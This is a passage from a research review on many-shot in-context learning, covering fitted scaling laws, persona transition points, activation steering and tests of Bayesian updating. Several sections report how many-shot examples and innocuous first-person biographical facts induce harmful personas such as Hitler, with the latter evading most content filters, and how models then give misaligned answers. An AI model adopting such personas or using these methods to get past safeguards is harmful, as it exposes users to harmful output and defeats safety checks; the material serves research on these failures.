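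Exponentiating an average log-probability gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is never higher than the average response rate. For example, if the new behavior has a probability of 90% on one question and 0.1% on another, the average probability is 45%, but the average negative log-likelihood is 3.5, which corresponds to 3%. A curve computed this way from a published power law will therefore put the transition too late, sometimes by a lot, whenever the probabilities differ between questions.

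### What training and model size change

Anil and colleagues tracked the fitted curves during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes the model's own responses. Both raised the intercept, the height of the line on logarithmic axes, so the unwanted behavior started out rarer, but neither reduced the exponent. Training aimed specifically at many-shot failures had the same effect, and K did not shift noticeably. Changes in the randomness of the model's outputs explained only a small part of the intercept's rise under reinforcement learning.

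In the Gompertz example, training that doubled C from 10 to 20 would raise N* from 208 shots to 833. This would delay the shift, but enough shots could still produce it.

When the examples in the context supported harmless answers, enough supervised fine-tuning did change the exponent, flattening the slope almost to zero, because the model already gave such answers without the examples. Training could therefore remove the effect of context on a behavior it encouraged, but not on one it suppressed.

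Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their Bayesian law. They compared Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 Meta model, before and after instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning lowered the prior for harmful requests and for three undesirable personality traits, but the posterior still reached its maximum with enough shots. However, when they trained small models on the artificial language GINC and then on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, the second step also reduced the models' knowledge of the individual concepts, including the one it was meant to favor. The finding that training changes only the starting point may therefore depend on the kind and amount of training.

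The two accounts still predict different transition shapes. The relative width of the transition should shrink if training lowers a prior, but stay the same if training raises C in a pure power law. Measuring one behavior's transition before and after safety training would help distinguish the accounts.

Model size had a less consistent effect. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer shots. A larger exponent also means a narrower transition, but a phase transition in the strict sense would require the exponent to keep growing without limit. But on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Anil and colleagues accurately fit an older model family using the same exponent for every size and varying only the level K. That formula did not fit the psychopathy questions, so neither pattern is general.

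### Four formulas that fit about equally well

Arora and colleagues compared four formulas on seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They tested the models on two reasoning benchmarks, three personality questionnaires and a set of harmful requests. The formulas were the power law, their own Bayesian law, a bounded power law that replaces n with 1 + n/n_c so that the value at zero shots is finite, and a logistic law, a sigmoid in the logarithm of n. The errors below are relative to the average probability.

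| Formula | Average error on seven real models |
|---|---|
| Power law | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power law | 0.1637 |
| Logistic law | 0.1599 |
| Bayesian law | 0.1628 |

On real models, most differences between the formulas' errors were not statistically significant, although the one between the logistic and Bayesian laws was. Error varied far more between models than between formulas, with every formula at about 0.07 on Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.29 on Gemma 2B. The Bayesian law has a slightly lower average error than the bounded power law only because of Gemma 7B. Averaged over the other six models, the bounded power law has the lower error.

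The four formulas differed more in forecasting than in fitting complete curves. In forecasts from the first 5% of the synthetic curves, the Bayesian law did best and the bounded power law did worst, with an error of 0.114, even though the bounded power law had fitted the complete curves slightly more closely.

Formulas that give similar values within the measured range can differ widely outside it. A logistic law matched to the Gompertz example at 16 and 256 shots stays within 5 percentage points of it between those counts. At one shot, however, the logistic law puts the rate of the new behavior at 0.7%, about 150 times the Gompertz curve's 0.005%. At 4,096 shots, the old behavior survives in 6% of responses under the logistic law and 14% under the Gompertz curve. The fits support the claim that average behavior changes smoothly over the tested range, but they are weak evidence of how rare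 the new behavior is at the start or how long the old one lingers.

They also do not identify the process behind the curve. Suppose the negative log-likelihood for each question falls exponentially toward its minimum, as the Bayesian law predicts once the matching task dominates, but the rate differs between questions. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a common skewed distribution, the average of these curves is exactly a bounded power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) documents a similar effect for repeated attempts at a problem. The negative log of the success rate fell exponentially on each problem, but the negative log of the average success rate fell as a power law. The power law appeared only when the set contained enough very hard problems.

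A power law can also arise without any inference about tasks. Anil and colleagues analyzed a simplified model in which one component averages a signal from each example. As the number of examples n grows, the average of these noisy signals varies less, and the gap between the expected probability of the behavior and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They left testing this in real models to future work. *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (Joo and Klabjan, 2025) gives another reason to expect slow change in long contexts. In its stylized settings, in-context learning was as efficient as an ideal Bayesian learner at first but fell well behind it in long contexts.

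### Newer models and curves that turn down

The models in those experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones can make most of the shift within a few examples. On the altered arithmetic of *MatheMagic*, GPT-5 scored 19.8% with no examples, 73.7% with 8, 83.8% with 64 and 87.7% with 512, so four-fifths of the gain came from the first eight. It started at about 20% because the altered rule gives the ordinary answer to some questions. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) also found that Seedance 2.5, a video generator, often began near 100% error and improved sharply after a single example.

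*MatheMagic* includes a control experiment that shows how much the old behavior can slow the change. When familiar operators had swapped meanings, so that "+" might stand for multiplication, Qwen2.5 72B scored 28.8% with 8 examples and 44.5% with 512. When the operators were arbitrary letters instead, it scored 96.4% with 8 examples. The operations to infer were the same kind, but the letters had no established arithmetic meaning to override. Across most of the altered rules, the model also passed through an intermediate stage, which a formula with only two competing behaviors leaves out. As examples accumulated, it gave fewer ordinary answers and more answers that were wrong under both the old rule and the new one.

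Many curves level off well before the context is full. *MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling et al., 2025) gave 15 models between 4 and 2,048 input-output pairs and asked them to apply the underlying rule to a new input. Most models stopped improving by 256 pairs. The paper attributes this to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of its context, being spread too thinly over uninformative examples. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu et al., 2026) found that on a task with 77 kinds of banking query, Llama 3.1 8B kept improving until it had 50 to 70 examples of each kind, or roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in all.

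Where accuracy plateaus also depends on which examples are used. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash on classifying questions by type. Accuracy barely changed after 50 shots when the examples were chosen for their similarity to the test question, but it was still rising between 150 and 200 shots when they were chosen at random. The number of shots is a rough proxy for the amount of evidence, so a transition point measured with one selection method may not hold for another.

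Performance sometimes falls as examples accumulate, which none of the four formulas allows. Arora and colleagues had excluded the last tenth of each context window because many models degraded there. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) studied that region, using up to about a million tokens of examples to improve translation to and from Javanese and Sundanese. Quality rose, leveled off at around 16,000 to 65,000 tokens and then dropped in the second half of the window. Some configurations declined gradually. Others, particularly Qwen2.5 7B with paired translations, fell abruptly, occasionally to below the score with no examples. But the researchers doubled the amount of text at each step, so the last two measurements are about half a million tokens apart, and a drop between them could have been sudden or gradual.

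Other experiments found declines with far fewer examples. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), accuracy on algebra problems leveled off at about 10 examples and usually fell beyond 50. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that adding demonstrations helped at first but eventually lowered accuracy below that of a prompt with none. In *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (2025), more examples of chemical reactions helped GPT-4.1, hurt Claude 3.5 Haiku and had no clear effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

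The content of the examples, not just their length, can lower a model's score. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.3% without examples and 55.9% with them. Blocking the final token's attention to the examples, while leaving them in the prompt, raised the score to 59.3%. In this case the examples' content caused the drop, and the extra length was harmless or slightly helpful.

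Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, found that examples with worked reasoning often made ordinary models, including Llama 3.3 70B, worse at math, whereas models trained to reason before answering kept improving up to 128 examples. Qwen3-14B's geometry score rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128. The order of the examples also mattered more as their number grew, the reverse of what happens on simple classification tasks. Any theory that only adds up the evidence from each example has trouble explaining this.

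*EdgeBench* (2026) extends the comparison to agents that accumulate experience over hours. The scores of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 over 12-hour runs fitted a log-sigmoid, an S-curve in the logarithm of time, with either a 200,000-token or a 1-million-token context window. The larger window raised scores by 5.8 points after 2 hours and by 4.4 after 12. The resemblance to the logistic law is suggestive at best, because the agents could also store notes and files outside the context.

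A recent result differs sharply from the 2024 curves for unwanted behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model, had 100 harmful medical exchanges in its context, none of its answers to 194 medical questions was harmful. Claude 2.0 had complied with 14% to 37% of harmful requests at only 64 shots, although the requests were of a different kind. Zero out of 194 is compatible with a true rate of harmful answers of up to about 1.5%, and the transition could lie beyond 100 shots.

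The context also affected how often Qwen3.5-9B gave an answer at all. With correct examples, it answered all 240 medical questions. It left 21 unanswered when 75% of the examples were harmful, 36 at 90% and 46 at 100%, often because it kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Harmful answers may also have become more likely while remaining rare, but checking that would require their log-probabilities, not just counts.

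## Persona experiments: where the switch falls and what moves it

Bigelow and colleagues tried to predict and move the point at which a new behavior takes over, which cannot be read off a smooth average curve alone. They tested five personas that chat models rarely show unprompted. Three are psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, which psychologists call the "dark triad". The other two are moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning.

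### Predicting the transition point

Each persona came with 1,000 yes-or-no questions about what the model would say. The persona's answer was "yes" for half and "no" for half, so a model could not match the persona just by agreeing with everything.

Bigelow and colleagues tested 25 shot counts from 0 to 128. At each count they drew 100 random sequences of examples, followed each with a random question, and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model. They averaged the results over the 100 sequences and repeated the series at 29 strengths of steering, some pushing toward the persona and some away from it. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, with two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, as checks.

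This produced 725 averages for each persona and model. The researchers fitted their belief-dynamics equation to these averages, using three adjustable parameters for the context and a fourth for steering. To test the fit, they left out about three neighboring steering strengths at a time and predicted the missing results. The table gives the correlations between the predicted and measured results.

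| Setting | All conditions | Transition point N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | – |
| Relabelled sentiment | 0.96 | – |
| High-prior traits | 0.87 | – |

In the sentiment task, the examples were financial sentences whose labels (positive, neutral, negative) had swapped meanings. The models needed substantially more shots to learn the new mapping than to adopt a persona. They already tended to claim the high-prior traits, such as an interest in science or music. The equation fits these traits less well, and Bigelow and colleagues note that belief sometimes rises more sharply or levels off earlier than the equation predicts.

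The correlations are impressive, but the held-out data were unseen steering strengths, and at every strength used for fitting, the equation was fitted to the whole curve up to 128 shots. The test therefore shows that the curves share one form and shift predictably under steering, but not that a switch at the fiftieth shot could be forecast from the first ten. A high correlation can also hide large errors, since predictions that put every transition at exactly twice the true shot count would still have a correlation of 1. Bigelow and colleagues report that the predicted boundaries line up with the measured ones, which makes such a large error unlikely.

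They also chose personas they expected to reach nearly 100% within 128 shots, so the results can show where the switch falls among behaviors that do switch, but not how common such behaviors are.

### Moving the curve with steering

To build a steering direction, Bigelow and colleagues recorded the model's activations for questions followed by the persona's answer, recorded them again with the opposite answer, and took the average difference. They then added a multiple m of that difference to the activations at one layer while the model processed the prompt. The full equation is

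log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

where a is the effect of one unit of steering and the other terms are as before. Steering adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the context contains. Because b is the prior log-odds, the researchers interpret steering as a change to the prior.

The earlier example with b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5 shows what this does to the curve.

| Steering contribution (am) | Starting probability | Shots to 10% | N* | Shots to 90% | Relative width |
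|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.03% | 34 | 64 | 104 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0.25% | 14 | 36 | 67 | 1.5 |
| +2 | 1.8% | 3 | 16 | 38 | 2.2 |

Steering toward the persona makes the transition happen 20 shots earlier, while equally strong steering away from it delays the transition by 28 shots. The shifts are unequal because of diminishing returns. Steering away also makes the transition proportionally sharper, as a lower prior would.

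Near the boundary, small changes in steering or context have large effects. At 36 shots the unsteered probability is 50%, and steering that adds 1 to the log-odds raises it to 73%. The same steering raises it only from 1.8% to 4.7% at 4 shots, and from 98.2% to 99.3% at 100 shots. Without steering, going from 25 to 49 shots raises the probability from 27% to 73%, while going from 100 to 124 adds only about one percentage point. The change is continuous and follows the steep middle of the sigmoid, although Bigelow and colleagues describe the two sides of the boundary as distinct phases.

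The fit supports the claim that steering and context add up on the log-odds scale, which is what matters for predicting a switch. Calling the steering term a "prior" goes slightly beyond the data, because steering would add the same constant to the log-odds if it supplied a fixed amount of extra evidence.

Even that holds only for moderate steering. For Llama-3.1-8B, the response stayed regular for m between −3 and 3 on the dark-triad personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. Beyond some strength, the answers drifted toward an even split between "yes" and "no", even in contexts long enough to have established the persona. A 50% rate there indicates that the model is broken, not that it is at a boundary between two personas. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes the same pattern, with log-odds almost linear in steering strength when the strength is small and strongly nonlinear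 when it is large. Its formula multiplies the linear term by a factor that decays as the activations move away from the region the model normally uses.

Steering worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in phi-4-mini, a small model. Bigelow and colleagues built their directions by a single method and allowed for only two concepts. When there are more concepts, steering one can also change others. In *Stories in Space* (2026), which tracks many concepts at once as a model reads a story, steering toward sadness also changed the model's belief in anger.

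The researchers acknowledge that the equation describes averages over the 100 sequences better than it describes the raw data. Most of the models were also small. The equation also fit Llama-3.1-70B, but that model began to match the personas after only a few examples. A switch that takes three or four examples leaves too few data points to say much about its shape.

### Harmless facts about a notorious man

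All the shots in these experiments demonstrate the kind of answer that the researchers then measure. Examples of one behavior might also change another, which would be more worrying. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that narrow examples led models from four families (Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen) to give misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions.

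Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, went further by using harmless examples. Their contexts contained questions and first-person answers about Adolf Hitler's life, covering his birthplace, favorite music and daily habits. No single fact identified him, and none was an ethical or political statement. The researchers then asked the model five questions about its identity, such as its name, its mother's name and its year of birth. They asked each question 20 times in separate conversations, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the replies.

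Llama 3.3 70B answered as Hitler half the time after about six facts and nearly always by fifteen. The belief-dynamics equation fits this curve well too. Berczi and colleagues call the transition sharp, and it does take only a handful of messages. It is less sharp relative to N*, because going from 50% to nearly 100% may have taken as many as nine more facts, compared with about six for the first half of the change. The 50% figure is also ambiguous because it combines five questions. The model might have answered each question as Hitler half the time, or it might always have given his birth year and never his mother's name.

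Berczi and colleagues also asked the model five open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had the answers scored for alignment from 0 to 100. Llama's average fell from about 92 to about 53. (They also give a score of 20 to 30% at 32 facts, and don't reconcile the two figures.) These questions invite a character to give his views. On a broader set of 38, which included daily life, science and ethics, and AI and society, the average fell only from about 91 to about 74. The persona made little difference on many of the added questions. The measured misalignment therefore depends on which questions are asked, even for one persona in one model.

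Kim, Berczi and Ududec's full paper extended the work to nine personas and thirteen models. The rate at which models adopted a persona's identity again rose along an S-curve, passing 50% after 3 to 10 facts. Models fully adopted harmless personas with almost no misalignment, but with harmful personas they voiced the figure's characteristic views on unrelated questions at rates of up to 80%. The harmless personas are a useful control, because they would have had a similar effect if a long run of biographical questions simply wore down a model's safety training. Because each fact is innocuous, content filters flagged only 3% of these inputs, compared with 24–33% for an equivalent direct instruction.

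The switch point depends on both the model and the persona. In the original experiments, Qwen3-Next 80B was slower than Llama to take on the Hitler persona, and GPT-OSS 120B was slower still. GPT-4.1's identity score leveled off at about 90%, and its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. But the order reversed with the Terminator, the film character who is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. When the prompt set the date to 1984, GPT-4.1 gave evil answers 44% of the time after a single example and eventually 70–79% of the time, while Llama reached only about 30% by 32 examples. Counting examples can't show whether GPT-4.1's change was gradual or abrupt, because more than half of it happened between zero examples and one, and no smaller step is possible.

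### Claiming an identity without acting on it

*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) separately scores two things that the first study tended to combine. One score, from 0 to 1, measures how firmly a model speaks as the persona, including when someone asks it to drop the persona. The other measures how far its behavior moves toward harm, mainly through refusals and alignment questions. The table shows results for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books.

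| How the persona was introduced | Depth of persona | Drift in values |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Instruction: "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Same, plus an instruction to answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

After 32 examples, the model introduced itself as Voldemort but still refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. This may be because biographical facts supply an identity without telling the model to answer in character. In the last two rows, a name alone produced most of the identity but little of the behavior, while an explicit instruction to answer in character changed the model's values much more. An S-curve for "says it is Voldemort" could therefore be complete when the curve for harmful help has barely started to rise, so the transition point of the first would be a poor estimate of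 the transition point of the second.

Claude Haiku 4.5 barely moved from its baseline when given examples in context. Even a direct instruction to be Voldemort produced a depth of only 0.35, against 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude seldom refused the identity questions and mostly kept answering as an assistant, so refusals don't explain the gap. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's character and safety training is responsible, but did not test this directly. Most of these scores rest on eight samples per question. The three models compared all predate 2026, so the result is evidence that resistance is possible, but not that newer models generally have it.

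The models may be role-playing when they switch. A reader of *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* commented that when 15 of the question-and-answer pairs were put into a single user message, Llama 3.3 70B often discussed the mystery person in the third person or remarked that someone seemed to be piecing together a profile. The researchers replied that they had seen the same thing and that persona induction through context is "largely role-play".

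On that view, N* measures how many clues the model needs to infer which persona the prompt implies. The way the clues are presented would then matter as well as their number. Kim and colleagues presented the facts as conversational turns, so that the model appeared to have been speaking as this person all along. According to *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, models act on personas consistent with the behavior already in their context. Facts in the model's own voice should be stronger evidence for a persona than the same facts quoted by a user, though the reader's informal trial is too small to establish this.

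### One context, two personas

Berczi and colleagues also put two personas in the same context. They mixed Hitler facts with an equal number of ordinary assistant answers, such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace", and put formatting tags around the Hitler facts only. When the final question had the tags, the model answered as Hitler almost 100% of the time. Without them, it stayed close to the ordinary assistant. Moving the tags to the assistant answers reversed the pattern, so the tags determined which persona the model adopted. In both versions, the model adopted the tagged persona after fewer examples.

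An equation with one running total of evidence can't produce this result, because the context before the final question is the same in both cases and the equation would predict the same persona for both. The Bayesian account can still explain it by adding a third concept, "Hitler when tagged, assistant otherwise", which fits the mixed context better than either persona alone. But then N* has to be measured separately for each cue. The probability the model assigns to this conditional persona may rise gradually, even though its behavior switches as soon as a tag appears in a message.

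Something similar happens in fine-tuning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models under various prompts. The further a training prompt's persona was from the model's default persona, the more the learned behavior depended on that prompt.

### Why some examples produced no switch

Three datasets from earlier fine-tuning research, consisting of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, had essentially no effect on a model's persona, even with 90 examples in the context. Berczi and colleagues conclude that context can induce a persona only if the training data already contain a coherent, widely represented character that fits the examples. Hitler meets this condition because many documents tell the same story of his life, while a list of dishes doesn't obviously point to any one character.

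The bird names complicate this explanation. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) recount in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that fine-tuning on archaic bird names makes a model answer like someone from the 1800s. The explanation still holds if fine-tuning builds this character. But if fine-tuning only selects a character the model already contains, this one was available and the context failed to bring it out. A plausible alternative is that each example was weak evidence. An ordinary assistant can also name birds, so a list of them does little to favor the nineteenth-century naturalist over the assistant. An assistant would almost never say "I was born in Austria near the German border" about itself, so that example is stronger evidence for a persona.

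Weak evidence can easily look like no effect. In the example with b = −6 and α = 0.5, cutting γ to a tenth raises N* from 36 examples to 3,600. After 90 examples, the probability would have risen only from 0.25% to 0.64%, and 100 responses would have about an even chance of including none in the new persona. The null results are good evidence that 90 examples were not enough, but they don't show whether the model lacks the persona or would switch to it only far beyond the tested range. Distinguishing these two cases would require the log-odds.

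Sturgeon and colleagues provide a better test of familiarity, because they kept the format the same and changed the person. They applied Berczi and colleagues' method to Llama 3.3 70B with 15 personas. Ten were historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were generic types such as a Victorian spiritualist. The worldview score in the table rates, from 0 to 100, how much the answers to open-ended questions sounded like the character.

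| Facts in context | Identity adopted | Worldview score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 3.2 |
| 6 | 10.4% | 4.9 |
| 8 | 15.2% | 7.2 |
| 10 | 25.1% | 13.1 |
| 15 | 37.3% | 25.5 |
| 20 | 46.9% | 28.4 |
| 32 | 50.4% | 30.4 |

The more famous characters reached 80–100% adoption, while the more obscure ones stayed at 0%. Every persona came with first-person biographical facts, so the format can't explain the difference, and the result supports the claim that a persona must be familiar. That support is weaker if many of the zeros came from the generic types, because two of the five identity questions ask for a name and a birthplace, which a generic type such as a Victorian spiritualist doesn't have. If all five generic types scored zero, the ten real people would have averaged about 76%.

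Plotted as a single curve, the table mostly shows how many of the 15 personas had switched at each number of facts. The curve rises slowly and reaches 50% only at around 32 facts, five times as many as the Hitler persona needed in the same model. But 32 is not a typical transition point for these personas, because many had switched well before then and others had not moved at all.

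## What averaged curves hide: single runs and departures from Bayesian updating

The fifteen-persona curve from Sturgeon and colleagues rose gradually mainly because different personas switched at different points. Averaging runs of a single persona can also produce a gradual curve. Experimenters usually draw a fresh set of examples for each run, and some sets are more persuasive than others, so the runs may switch at different shot counts.

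### Ten runs that jump and ten that slide

Suppose an experimenter carries out ten runs of 40 shots each. In each run, the probability of the new behavior jumps from 0% to 100% at a single shot. The jump comes at shot 4 in the first run, shot 8 in the second, and so on up to shot 40 in the tenth. In a second set of ten runs, the probability instead rises by 2.5 percentage points with each shot in every run.

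| Shots | Average, both sets | Jumping runs | Sliding runs | Chance that two answers from one sliding run agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 2 at 100%, 8 at 0% | all at 20% | 68% |
| 16 | 40% | 4 at 100%, 6 at 0% | all at 40% | 52% |
| 20 | 50% | 5 at 100%, 5 at 0% | all at 50% | 50% |
| 32 | 80% | 8 at 100%, 2 at 0% | all at 80% | 68% |

The two averages coincide at every fourth shot. If more of the jumps fell near shot 20, the first average would be an S-curve. An experimenter who takes one answer from each run can't tell the sets apart, because at 20 shots both sets show the new behavior about half the time. Taking several answers from the same context distinguishes them, since two answers from a jumping run always agree. If the experimenter can see output probabilities, one reading per run is enough.

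Real runs may fall between these extremes. Suppose each run takes 10 shots to go from 10% to 90%, and the transition points vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 shots. The averaged curve then takes about 28 shots to make the same rise. Aligning the runs at their transition points before averaging would recover the 10-shot rise.

A steep averaged curve is much better evidence about single runs than a gradual one. If ten runs each jump from 0% to 100%, their average can climb from 10% to 90% within two shots only if eight of them jump within those two shots. Runs that each change gradually over 40 shots can't produce such a climb. The persona curves in the previous section average many random sequences, so a typical run may well have changed over fewer shots than those curves suggest.

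### From random-looking flips to repetition

One way to avoid the problem is to use contexts that need no averaging. In their 2023 study of binary sequences, Bigelow and colleagues gave models coin flips that repeated a fixed pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. Each pattern has only one context of each length, so each curve follows a single text as it grows.

In one task, text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, had to judge whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced a sequence of coin flips. Its confidence was measured by the probability it assigned to each answer. For all nine patterns tested, the model was highly confident that a short sequence was random, then rapidly became just as confident that a longer one was not. The length at which it switched differed from pattern to pattern.

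In the other task, the model continued the sequence itself. Bigelow and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the continuations that kept to the pattern. For a three-flip pattern and six further flips, only 3 of the 64 possible continuations qualify, so a fair coin would score 4.7%. With little context, the models produced random-looking flips that avoided long runs of the same side, as people tend to. With enough context, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct almost always followed the pattern. The change was smoother for text-davinci-003 on longer patterns, and its score never approached 100%. Requiring six correct flips in a row makes any change look sharper, but the first task doesn't have this problem because its answer is a single word.

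The researchers interpret the sharp transitions as model selection, in which behavior follows only the leading hypothesis. But a learner that averaged the two hypotheses could also change sharply. Each flip has a probability of one half if the flips are random and one if they follow a known pattern, so every flip that fits doubles the pattern's odds, adding 0.69 to its log-odds. The averaging learner would go from 10% to 90% confidence in the pattern in about six flips, after a long flat stretch if the pattern had a low prior. Under model selection, the answer would instead jump at a single flip, with no intermediate probabilities.

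A model's own output can also shift its later behavior. When Bigelow and colleagues asked two versions of ChatGPT to simulate a coin weighted toward tails, most of the sequences ended up repeating "Tails". Each generated flip became part of the context, so an early run of tails could make further tails more likely. Two runs from the same prompt can therefore diverge by chance alone, even if the probabilities change smoothly with the context.

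### Strategies that trade places

Researchers have to infer the competing hypotheses in large models from behavior, but they can write them down for small models trained for the purpose. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers, small versions of the network behind most language models, on sequences from ten-state Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

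A network can predict the next state by retrieval, finding the training chains that best match the context, or by inference, estimating a chain from the context alone. Either approach can use the frequency of single states or of pairs of neighboring states, which gives four strategies. A weighted blend of the four reproduced the networks' predictions almost exactly.

The blend of strategies can change with the length of the context. Park and colleagues shuffled the states in a context, which destroys the information in adjacent pairs but preserves how often each state appears. The network mostly used those frequencies to retrieve a chain when the shuffled context was short, and still found the right one, but with a long context it mostly inferred a chain from the scrambled pairs and got it wrong. In another setting, with 32 training chains, the error rose and then fell as the context grew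 and one strategy replaced another. A score can therefore get worse and then better while the evidence accumulates steadily.

Retrieval on its own can also get worse with more context. If the true chain was absent from training, the network gives more weight to the nearest training chain as the context grows. When the chains have many states, that chain usually predicts worse than the average of all the training chains.

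The close fit of the blends favors model averaging over model selection, at least in these networks. But Park and colleagues fitted the blends mainly at different stages of training, with the context fixed at 400 states. They describe some transitions over context as sharp, and the fits don't show whether a network's behavior on a single sequence passes through a blend during such a transition.

Wurgaft and colleagues predicted and found a rapid change between memorizing and generalizing strategies at the point where the two have equal odds. But this change occurs over training steps or the number of training tasks. In their equation, the context affects what each strategy predicts but not the balance between them.

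The two strategies still produce differently shaped curves over context. In one task, the model predicts the next ball drawn from an urn containing eight types. The generalizing strategy adds one imaginary ball of each type to the observed counts, so after n draws its estimate has moved n/(n+8) of the way from uniform to the observed frequencies. As in the earlier regression example, it moves fastest at the start. The memorizing strategy shifts weight among a limited set of known urns. If two of them are the main candidates, its prediction follows an S-curve from one to the other. Whether a change over context looks gradual or abrupt can therefore depend on which strategy the model learned in training.

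### Predictions that should not drift

All these strategies are Bayesian given some prior. Whether large language models update in a Bayesian way is a separate question. One test uses the martingale property, which requires a Bayesian learner's current prediction to equal the average of its future predictions when the order of the data carries no information.

Suppose a coin has landed heads 30 times in 50 flips. A Bayesian who started by treating every bias as equally likely gives the next flip a 31/52 chance of heads, or about 59.6%. That estimate rises to 60.4% if the flip is heads and falls to 58.5% if it is tails. Weighted by their probabilities, the two new estimates average exactly 31/52. The average is also 31/52 if the Bayesian only imagines the next flip, or the next thousand, because imagined data contain no new information.

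Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a drug trial to show why departures from Bayesian updating matter in practice. The trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients, and the company could ask a language model to generate the other 50 results before deciding whether to stop early. If the generated results shift the model's average prediction, the model has invented evidence, which the researchers call an "introspective hallucination".

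The experiments covered six models, including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4, though only some used GPT-4. In the coin-flip test, each model was given 50 flips and then generated more. When generating 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent when the models generated 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on shorter sequences, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on made-up patient records written in words. As Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 were given more flips, their uncertainty also shrank more slowly than it should have.

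Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, which is well supported if "Bayesian" means exact Bayesian updating. The failures over long sequences are weaker evidence than they appear because, as the researchers point out, small lapses add up. If a model has a 1% chance of a lapse at each step, 22% of 25-step sequences and 63% of 100-step sequences will contain at least one. But lapses would add up the same way in any long output, so they matter for forecasting even if they are weak evidence about the underlying rule.

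A model could pass the test and still switch abruptly within single runs. For example, a Bayesian model might start out 50% sure that it should play a certain persona, then keep adding its own answers to the context. Half of its runs may switch to near 0% and the other half to near 100%, while the average across runs stays at 50% throughout.

The property also doesn't apply directly to most conversations, where order matters. For example, a correction means something different before a mistake than after it. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the test only to the model's own successive answers to a question and doesn't assume that order is irrelevant. A model passes if its answers so far give no reason to expect its next ones to move in any particular direction.

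### Short memories and trained updates

Coin flips also let researchers compare a model's predictions with the correct Bayesian answer at every step. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested began with a bias toward heads. Telling models without instruction tuning that a coin was unfair had little effect, and they mostly kept giving heads a 60–80% chance. Three example flips helped considerably, but even 100 didn't bring the models all the way to the right probability.

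The researchers then switched the coin's bias partway through, from 75% heads for the first 50 flips to 25% for the next 50. Standard Bayesian updating, which counts all flips equally, adapted too slowly to match the models. A version with forgetting, which multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a factor γ each time a new one arrives, fitted much better. This γ is unrelated to the one that measured strength of evidence.

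The table shows what some of the fitted values imply. The last column starts from an estimate of 50% after a long series of flips, or after 50 flips if there is no forgetting.

| Model | γ | Weight of a flip five steps back | Estimate after one more heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 1 | 100% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.91 | 63% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 53% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 16% | 65% |
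| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 2% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.31 | 0.3% | 85% |

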